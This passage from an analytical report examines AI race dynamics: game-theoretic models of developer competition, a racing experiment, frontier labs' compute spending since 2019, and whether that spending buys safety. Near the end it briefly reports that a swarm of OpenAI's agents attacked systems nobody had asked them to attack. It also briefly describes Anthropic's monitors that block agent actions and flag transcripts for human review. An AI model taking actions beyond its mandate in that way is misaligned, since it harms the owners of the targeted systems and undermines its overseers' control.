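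However, by hurrying, the developer adds to the hazard, though only a third as much as if all three hurried. It will therefore hurry unless a month is worth more than three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Baseline, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard to the other developers | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
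| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25% |

Under a common rule, all three developers would speed up or slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning would change. The decision would also affect the whole hazard instead of a third of it. They would accept delay whenever the value of a month was above 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule. In the baseline, competing developers give 50% of their compute to capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they give capability research 0.06% of their compute, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

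These figures are shaky because they depend heavily on assumptions. Gan chose the value of κ that makes developers spend 50% on research, rather than measuring it. If κ were half as large, they would spend 8%, and if it were twice as large, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows. The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, taken from the AI Futures Project. If the chance were 25%, the hurdle consistent with the same research share would be only 1.7%. If it were below about 12%, discounting and the shared hazard could explain a 50% research share without any contest.

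The baseline does show that neither force alone would produce such a fast race if the danger were really that high. Without the contest, developers would give 0.33% of their compute to research. If the contest remained but they counted the full hazard from their own research, they would give 3.1%.

### Whether rivals speed up or slow down

In Gan's model, developers' efforts are strategic complements for small changes if

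Π/B > N(N − 2)

and strategic substitutes if the prize is smaller than this. With three developers, the right side is 3. The prize in the baseline is exactly three times B, so a small change by one developer has no effect on the others.

This happens because a month's head start changes little for a developer that is almost certain to win or lose. With a prize of 3B, the proportional gain from that month is greatest when the developer's chance of winning is one third. Two equal developers each have a chance of one half. When one of them speeds up, the other's chance falls toward one third, so it has more reason to hurry. Three equal developers each start at one third, where the proportional gain is already greatest. With four or more, each starts below one third, so a rival's progress lowers its chance further and gives it less reason to hurry.

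If the same reasoning applies to unequal companies, those with valuable businesses to protect should back off sooner. A developer whose value lies almost entirely in its chance of winning is more likely to match a rival's effort. OpenAI and Anthropic would then be more likely to do so than Google, but Gan's model includes only identical developers, so it doesn't test this.

Gan also calculated what happens when one developer holds back a lot and the other two respond.

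| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (baseline) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one developer nearly stops, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to almost a half. This is past the peak, so the rivals' hurdle falls to about 7.5% and they cut research from 50% to 35%. But most of the benefit comes from the first developer's own restraint, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61% even if its rivals stayed at 50%. The rivals' cuts lower it by only about four more percentage points.

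The same formula applies to a developer that gets ahead by buying compute. In Gan's takeoff model, a developer with twice the compute arrives about 3.6 months early. Its rivals' chances of winning fall from 33% to 30%, and their hurdle falls from 8.25% to about 8.22%, so they hardly respond. A year's lead would lower their hurdle to about 7.8%. In the baseline, then, rivals ease off slightly whether one developer pulls ahead or falls behind, and the expected spiral of spending does not appear.

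The result is different if only two developers matter. Their efforts are then complements whatever the prize, and each would speed up in response to the other's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic could react more strongly to each other if they were the only competitors than if Google, xAI and Meta were also in the race.

### How the number of developers changes the pace

In the main version of Gan's model, adding developers makes each one race harder, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and contributes a smaller share of the total hazard.

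| Developers | Prize needed for complements | Hurdle, main version | Research share | Takeoff period | Hurdle if each developer adds a fixed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 7.5% |
| 3 | Over 3B | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 8.3% |
| 4 | Over 8B | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 8.0% |
| 5 | Over 15B | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 7.5% |

A commitment that kept a third developer out could therefore slow the race, even though it gave another developer more chips. With two developers instead of three, the takeoff period is almost ten months longer. If one of the two then doubled its compute and still gave 11% to research, it would finish in about 23 months, still later than the original 18 months.

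This depends heavily on how Gan counts the hazard. The main version holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given research share, so a new developer makes each existing one less dangerous. The last column gives each developer a fixed hazard, which seems more realistic if each could independently lose control of its models. Removing the third developer then lowers the hurdle only from 8.3% to 7.5%. The remaining two would give about 35% of their compute to research and take about 20 months. If one of them doubled its compute, it would finish in about 16 months, so on balance the commitment would bring AGI sooner. Total risk in this version still rises with the number of developers, at least from one to five, but mainly because more developers could lose control of their models.

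Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors speed up the race. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more companies shifts a larger share toward speed. Giving every company more resources also always brings AGI sooner.

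The two results suggest that the effect of a large compute order depends on where the chips come from. If a developer gets them from a rival that then drops out, the industry has the same resources and fewer competitors, so the race should slow. If they come from phone makers or new factories, AI companies have more resources, so the race should speed up. Memory prices suggest that much of the displacement in 2026 was of the second kind.

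Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs everyone 100, and winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a company that stays out can expect to lose 20. If it joins and has an equal chance of winning, it can expect to lose only 16, so it is better off joining, though both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI.

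*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating deployment as an investment that players can delay. It describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy early despite expecting a loss. This differs from preemption in Spence's sense because the players move early to avoid coming second, and nobody leaves the race.

But not every model predicts that more competitors are worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a group whose members compete by doing something that could kill them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes them less reckless, perhaps because each has a smaller chance of winning but would still die in a catastrophe. Polborn also co-wrote the model with the opposite result, so the disagreement probably comes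 from the assumptions rather than a mistake in either paper. This disagreement is a reason not to be confident that keeping competitors out would slow the race.

### When rivals can see each other slow down

Whether one developer's behavior matters depends on what its rivals would do otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so no commitment by one player can change the other's decision.

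If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each player would want to do whatever the other did. Some evidence suggests that AI companies see themselves in this situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said a pause would be hard to enforce.

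In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two companies continually choose how fast to advance while a safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is above that level. If racing made both companies' profits grow 10% a year and keeping pace with the safe level made them grow 5%, the companies would jointly prefer the slower pace when the constant risk from racing was above 5% a year. Even so, each might race because it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh study equilibria in which companies respond to current capabilities. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the risk is low, keeping pace with the safe level is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between.

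In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader eventually stops and waits. This is the opposite of a patent race, where the laggard gives up. The difference arises because development has no direct cost in this model, profits don't all go to the winner, and a company behind the frontier adds no danger by advancing. A developer that used a large compute purchase to get ahead could therefore expect its rival to try to catch up, but this would be much less dangerous than a race at the frontier.

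Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest models for a while, because one can build up a lead before the other notices. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies can't restart after stopping. If each finds out immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop. If they find out slowly enough, they may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company suspects that the other wouldn't stop under any circumstances. With enough suspicion, both race until disaster. Faster news doesn't always help, since it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

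UChicago Harris is more optimistic about one company acting alone. According to its account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a company credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan also finds that rivals slow down in response to large cuts, but only slightly. Presumably a credible commitment to move faster would make competitors speed up, but a compute contract is only weak evidence of that commitment, because the developer could use the chips to serve customers.

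### Research effort and compute are different choices

In these models of AI races, developers can't choose how much compute to commit to. In Gan's model, every developer's compute grows at the same fixed rate whatever its rivals do, and only the share used for research can change. Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same maximum speed, which neither can raise by spending more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries with more and fewer resources, but the companies choose only how to divide what they have.

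A rival facing a larger competitor could move more of its existing chips into research or buy more chips. Gan's model addresses the first response and makes it unusually easy, because developers in the model lose no revenue when they take compute away from customers. Buying chips is slower, and when chips are scarce, the larger competitor's order raises their price.

The older capacity models include the decision to buy. But they were built for ordinary products, so they leave out research that speeds up further research and any danger that companies share. No model discussed here covers every step from one developer's contract to its rivals' contracts and then to AGI. The models are mainly useful for showing which facts would make rivals' spending rise or fall.

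### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race between two companies, each played by one participant. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2, or half that in a tie.

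Only the winner risked a setback, which would take away all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of risk attitudes would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People in the 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe more often. The small difference between the 60% and 90% groups makes sense because a player needs only to be slightly ahead. Over nine rounds, one Unsafe choice is enough to beat someone who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% risk even in the most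 dangerous version.

The main findings come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. The clearest is that people tended to copy their rival, which looks like complementary effort. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just chosen it. The size of this effect depends on the method. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race, the ratio was about 1.9 in the main analysis and only 1.3 in one that allowed for lasting differences between pairs. The 1.3 result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

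The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by 21% or 26%, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the player's first move. Only the 26% reduction was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being further ahead instead made the player more likely to choose Unsafe again.

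Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one. Participants also couldn't buy a lasting advantage, so the experiment is a better guide to copying a rival's haste than to matching a rival's investment in a data center. Finally, the risks participants took endangered only themselves, whereas in the models of AI races a catastrophe hurts everyone.

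In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game with two to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models became more willing to choose Unsafe as the group size changed, and others didn't. The models' choices could also change when the researchers presented the same rules differently. Several models could recite the rules but made mistakes about the state of the race or the expected payoffs, so their behavior is weak evidence of how companies would respond to another competitor.

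## How rivals have responded since 2019

AI companies have often announced bigger spending plans soon after a rival did. The order of events shows only that the earlier plan wasn't a reply to the later one, not that it caused it, since both companies may have responded to the same demand. Internal documents are better evidence, especially when the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. Public statements by executives are weaker evidence, because executives are usually trying to persuade investors.

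### From Microsoft's first investment to ChatGPT

OpenAI itself began partly as a reaction to Google. Elon Musk, one of its founders, testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI when OpenAI started, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The clearest evidence of a company investing because of its rivals is *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), an email that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates on June 12, 2019. Scott wrote that he became "very, very worried" when he tried to work out how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million weights, because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had had the model for at least six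 months before Microsoft started, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, saying it explained "why I want us to do this". The following month, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

*A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reports that the email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Much of it is still blacked out. In the readable parts, Scott discusses Google's data centers, chips and software, and how they were improving Google's search and Gmail, but doesn't mention how much Google had spent. So Google's investment provoked a response, but only after it had produced something that Microsoft could see and couldn't easily copy.

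Microsoft put another $2 billion into OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion, about seven times what it had invested. A company expecting that return would have had good reason to invest even without competition from Google.

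Nadella testified that other potential investors had turned OpenAI down, though he was defending Microsoft in court and had an interest in stressing the risk it took. If he was right, Microsoft's first billion dollars was hard to replace and may have made more difference than many bigger contracts since. By 2026, several cloud companies wanted OpenAI's business, so losing any one of them would have mattered less.

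OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a month, Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared that people would use chatbots instead of its search engine (SiliconANGLE, 2022). 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* describes how Google moved staff from other work to AI products. In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI became public, Google announced a $300 million investment in Anthropic for a stake of about 10% (Fortune, 2023).

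Google's stake cost only 3% as much as Microsoft's deal, too little to match Microsoft's spending, but it helped fund another frontier developer that has since signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A small investment in another developer can intensify the race more in the long run than a large increase in a company's own budget.

Three years later the positions were reversed. In December 2025 Altman sounded the alarm at OpenAI over Google's Gemini 3 model, as Goldman (2025) reported. In both cases the company reacted to a rival's product. This fits models in which developers respond to rivals' current capabilities better than models in which they respond to rivals' capacity. If so, a compute contract might provoke rivals only years later, when it leads to a better model.

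### Stargate and the spending plans for 2025

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers in the United States. They promised $100 billion up front, according to *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever* (Goldman, 2025). Four large technology companies published their own plans at about the same time.

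| Company | Planned spending | Announced | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion on data centers, fiscal 2025 | Early January | – |
| Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 | January 24 | About 50% above 2024 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $75 billion in 2025 | Early February | Analysts expected about $60 billion |
| Amazon | $100 billion or more in 2025 | February 6 | At least 20% above 2024 |

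Microsoft's plan came before Stargate, so it can't have been a reply. Meta's came three days after, according to The Star's *Meta to spend up to $65 billion this year* (2025). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, said Stargate had "created urgency" for other companies to show that they were planning large investments too, according to Silicon UK's *Meta To Spend Up To $65bn On AI This Year*. That plausibly explains when Meta made its announcement, but it's less likely to explain the plan itself, which included the first phase of a two-gigawatt data center in Louisiana, according to Data Center Dynamics, and would have taken more than three days to prepare.

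Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the summer of 2024 that wasting a few billion dollars was better than missing out, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI*. By September 2025 he was saying much the same about a couple of hundred billion. He worried that Meta would build as if superintelligence were five years away and it would arrive in three. Another developer's large capital commitment could add to this fear by making him expect superintelligence sooner, even if Meta had no interest in matching that developer's budget.

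Alphabet's plan is the best candidate for a real response, because analysts' forecasts give a rough idea of what it would otherwise have spent. It planned to spend $75 billion, about $15 billion more than they expected, according to Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025). Stargate may explain some of the difference, but so may anything else Alphabet knew and the analysts didn't. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified its spending increase by calling AI probably the biggest technology shift since the internet, Fortune (2025) reported.

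Some people doubted Stargate from the beginning, including Musk, who said its investors didn't "actually have the money", according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Six months after the announcement, the venture had signed no deals and expected to start only one small data center that year, probably in Ohio, according to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025). After more than a year, it had no dedicated staff and no sites under development, according to Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*. OpenAI did get data centers under the Stargate name, including the one in Abilene, but through contracts with Oracle and others.

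Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each more than doubled their planned spending between 2025 and 2026, even though Stargate stalled. If they had raised their spending mainly to keep up with Stargate, we might expect them to have eased off when it did. Stargate may have given them an early push, but something else must have kept their spending growing.

One Stargate site comes closer to an experiment in what happens when a developer commits less. In 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a planned expansion at Abilene after financing talks stalled and they disagreed about demand forecasts. Meta and Nvidia reportedly stepped in to take the capacity, according to Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns*. OpenAI didn't necessarily end up with less compute. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*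 reports that Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of industrial compute, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. One site isn't much evidence, but it supports the view that in a tight market, other buyers take much of what a developer gives up.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese developers

The day before the Stargate announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics, coding and reasoning tests. DeepSeek had surprised researchers by saying it trained its models for a fraction of the usual cost. If American companies were spending so much because they thought the company with the largest cluster would win, this should have made them hesitate.

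Alphabet and Amazon announced spending increases within three weeks, with no visible hesitation. The large technology companies' combined spending for 2025 was on course to reach about $325 billion, 30% more than in 2024, according to Calcalist. Jassy said Amazon saw clear signs of demand for AI services, and its chief financial officer played down concerns about DeepSeek. Executives also expected cheaper models to increase total demand for compute, because more people would use them.

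This reasoning suggests that the companies were building for customers, but they could also have been racing. A company that learns a more efficient method from a competitor can use it on a larger cluster to get an even better model. DeepSeek's effect is also hard to measure because DeepSeek and Stargate appeared a day apart, and one could have pushed spending plans down while the other pushed them up.

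By Parrack's and Amodei's figures, China has stayed within about a year of the United States with roughly a ninth of the compute. This is strong evidence that a developer can stay fairly close to the leader without matching its spending. A large commitment therefore seems unlikely to drive competitors out of the race, especially if they can learn from the leader's models.

But American export controls have limited the Chinese companies' access to the best chips, so their smaller budgets don't show that they would choose to spend less. If they could buy those chips freely, they might respond to OpenAI's contracts by signing similar ones.

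### xAI's clusters and Anthropic's contracts

After xAI built its first Colossus data center in 2024, two rivals responded in ways other than building a larger one. OpenAI hired Brent Mayo, who had played a key part in building Colossus, to make sure that its partners finished their data centers on time (史, 2026, *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测*, in Chinese). Anthropic became a customer under the rental deal that Musk announced in May 2026 (TechStory, 2026).

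Anthropic's large contracts began in late 2025. In October it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and in November it promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. The Information reported a later agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom that covered 3.5 gigawatts. Under a July 2026 plan, Anthropic would start buying up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips in the first half of 2027. 金融界's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元 计划斥资超300亿美元建数据中心* (2026, in Chinese) covers this plan alongside OpenAI's new spending forecast and OpenAI's Georgia data center. Companies negotiate such deals for months, so neither developer was replying to the other's news that day.

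Rivals' responses to Anthropic's contracts are hard to identify because the companies that spent more afterwards were often its suppliers. When Google builds a data center after signing a contract with Anthropic, it may be trying to keep up with a competitor, or it may be filling the order. Either way, Google's accounts record the cost as capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

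At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, which would cover only about 13% of the purchase commitments even if Google spent all of it on them. Google is therefore building mostly for other customers and for itself, but these figures don't show whether competition with Anthropic is one of the reasons.

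### OpenAI's changing targets

OpenAI has revised its spending targets several times, which allows a rough test of whether its rivals are trying to match it. If they are, their spending plans should rise and fall with those targets.

The published targets don't all measure the same thing. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI expected to invest $1.4 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2033. Investors were uneasy, and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later told them OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion by 2030. 史 points out that the second figure covers fewer years and only compute. Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* reports a forecast of $665 billion for running and training AI over a similar period. The July figure of $750 billion comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI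 to spend more on data centers* (2026).

In November 2025, the bank HSBC forecast that $792 billion of the $1.4 trillion would fall between late 2025 and 2030 (Fortune, 2025).

| Figure | Date | Period | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | October 2025 | 2025–2033 | AI infrastructure | 史 |
| $792 billion | November 2025 | Late 2025–2030 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, HSBC's estimate | Fortune |
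| $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Compute | Stan |
| $665 billion | Early 2026 | To 2030 | Running and training AI | Muppidi and Palazzolo |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | To 2030 | Computing power | Semafor |
| $856 billion | July 2026, public in September | 2026–2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | Stan |

Most of the 57% drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from leaving out 2031 to 2033. The $600 billion February target is only 24% below HSBC's estimate for roughly the same years. The $856 billion plan is 43% above the February target but only 8% above HSBC's estimate. Stan warns that part of the increase since February could also come from a change of definition. We can't be sure, because HSBC was estimating from outside, but OpenAI's real plans to 2030 may have changed much less than the headline figures.

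Rivals also had reasons not to take the largest numbers literally. Nvidia's promised $100 billion added to the excitement about OpenAI in late 2025, but within weeks Nvidia warned in a securities filing that the companies might never reach a definitive agreement, Tech Times notes. OpenAI has since said that it commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", according to Tom's Hardware.

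Fitzgerald's figures show what the four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

| Company | Plan in early 2026 | Plan in July | Change in midpoint | Revision in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | +10% | None |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | +11% | None |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | +10% | Low end raised by $5 billion |
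| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | Up to +25% | Lowered by $5 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | Up to +14% | High end lowered by $5 billion |

The four rivals' first spending plans were already public by February 6 (Angelo, 2026, *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors*). OpenAI's lower target became public about two weeks later. By July, none of the four had cut its plan, and their combined total had risen by roughly $80–105 billion. So these rivals don't seem to have lowered their plans in response to OpenAI's lower target.

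The four companies don't seem to have raised their spending plans in response to OpenAI's forecasts. Their new plans in July came out at about the same time as the report of OpenAI's $750 billion forecast, too soon for anyone to have changed a budget because of it. After the $856 billion figure appeared in September, the companies' total hardly changed. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. By October it was too late to change much about 2026, but the companies said they would spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely.

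The similar increases at Amazon, Google and Meta between early 2026 and July suggest a shared cause. The cause might be demand, or it might partly be higher memory prices, which made the same data center cost more to build.

The test is evidence against the simple view that rivals match whatever total OpenAI announces. It doesn't show whether they respond to OpenAI's models, or to contracts they hear about before the public does, as Amazon and Microsoft might because they negotiate directly with OpenAI. It could also miss delayed responses, since a company that wants to respond when chips are short may not be able to spend the money until much later.

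OpenAI has also spent far less than the companies supposedly chasing it. It spent about $34 billion in 2025, including sales and marketing, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). S&P Global (2026) puts the 2026 capex plans of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $495 billion, up 61%, which implies they spent about $307 billion in 2025. OpenAI's entire spending was about 11% of that. Any of them could easily have matched it, and they were already spending far more for their own reasons.

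### Demand, revenue, finance and government policy

Most executives say they are spending more because customers want more than they can supply. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had risen 48% in a year, and Google Cloud's had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Fitzgerald also counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Google in October.

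These presentations are for investors, who care more about next year's revenue than about AGI, so the count doesn't prove much. But sales have grown, which could explain much of the increase in spending even if nobody were racing.

But frontier developers are responsible for some of this demand. In February 2026 OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud business to $138 billion over eight years, and it had already promised to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft. For those two companies, OpenAI's commitments are themselves evidence of demand, so a contract can lead a competitor to build more even if it isn't trying to beat OpenAI to AGI. If Amazon has spare capacity after OpenAI's contract ends, it can use that capacity for its own models.

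Rising revenue forecasts help to explain OpenAI's own compute target. Early in 2026 it expected more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, and the July presentation raised this to $350 billion, an increase of up to 25%. The compute target rose by 43%, so the better forecasts could account for a good part of that increase. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports that new cloud contracts also added to the total, and 史 adds that OpenAI was developing more of its own data centers because Stargate had gone badly. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, says the purpose is to give OpenAI's models an edge while companies compete for compute. Competition therefore probably played some part, but Hess doesn't link the increase to any particular rival's budget.

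Cheap finance seems to have mattered more for OpenAI than for the large technology companies. OpenAI depends on outside money, and it lowered its public target when investors became nervous. The technology companies have kept spending despite worsening finances. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capex, fell 70% in a year to about $62 billion. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% in a day after its October results, its worst trading day ever, and it still expects to spend significantly more in 2027. If cheap finance were the main reason for their spending, these companies should have started to cut back.

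Government policy could also have led all the companies to change their plans at once. President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order the day before he hosted the Stargate announcement, and he presented the project as a way to stay ahead of China. Any company planning a data center in early 2025 could expect fewer obstacles, whether or not it was responding to Stargate. Policy can't explain why spending accelerated in particular months of 2026, but it may have made all the plans larger.

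None of these explanations entirely rules out competition. Jassy told investors in October that it might be more convenient to spread Amazon's spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity wasn't like that. Amazon can't build slowly and keep customers waiting, as a company with no competitors could, because customers who don't get chips from Amazon will try Microsoft or Google. Strong demand makes companies hurry partly because rivals are ready to meet it. This race for customers would probably continue even if one AGI developer spent much less, though the data centers built for it can also train frontier models.

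## Whether the money also buys safety

Giving a developer more compute usually brings AGI somewhat sooner, but the same money can pay for research that makes AGI less dangerous. With enough of this research, the spending could reduce the risk even though everyone has less time to prepare.

### Why safety might need a rich developer

Some safety research is impossible without very capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers had little to study. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight. If he's right, much of the most useful safety research became possible only because companies spent heavily on capabilities.

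Frontier models can also do some of the safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Humans chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed all the experiments.

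This example supports large budgets less than it might seem to. A university lab could afford $18,000, which is about a ten-thousandth of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. Anthropic has also said that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026, in Chinese). But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so researchers probably need some experiments at that scale too.

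Researchers also need access to a frontier model, but which company builds it matters less. If Anthropic had spent less, researchers could have studied OpenAI's or Google's best models instead, if those companies let them. Anthropic's spending therefore helps most where its safety staff can do work that its rivals wouldn't allow or fund.

Other safety work has to grow with the use of AI. Anthropic runs a system that checks its agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A developer that runs ten times as many agents needs roughly ten times as much compute to watch them, so part of a growing safety budget only keeps up with the developer's own growth.

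A successful developer might also raise safety standards at other companies. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a commentator's blog, explains the reasoning. A company that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, or companies that care less will set the standard there. This position helps it hire the best alignment researchers and gives it credibility with governments, and rivals copy the practices they see working.

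It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's influence has led rivals to adopt safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which came first, in September 2023. But *Two Anthropics* notes that large companies facing similar regulatory pressure could have developed similar policies anyway. It also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it competes with them for revenue and contracts. If so, Anthropic's spending could reduce its influence on rivals as well as add to it.

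In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. This is some evidence that standards are spreading, though the government was involved, and Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Anthropic doesn't rely on imitation alone, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* includes the goal of making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law".

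Amodei no longer thinks investing in safety is enough. He wrote in September that developers must also slow down so that safety work can keep up. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He still wants developers to spend heavily on safety, because he expects an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk only if they use it to advance alignment.

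### The amount and the share

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on safety research and $950 million on capability research, then raises a lot of money and increases these to $500 million and $9.5 billion respectively. The developer can truthfully say that it has increased safety spending tenfold, though a critic can point out that safety still gets only 5% of its research spending.

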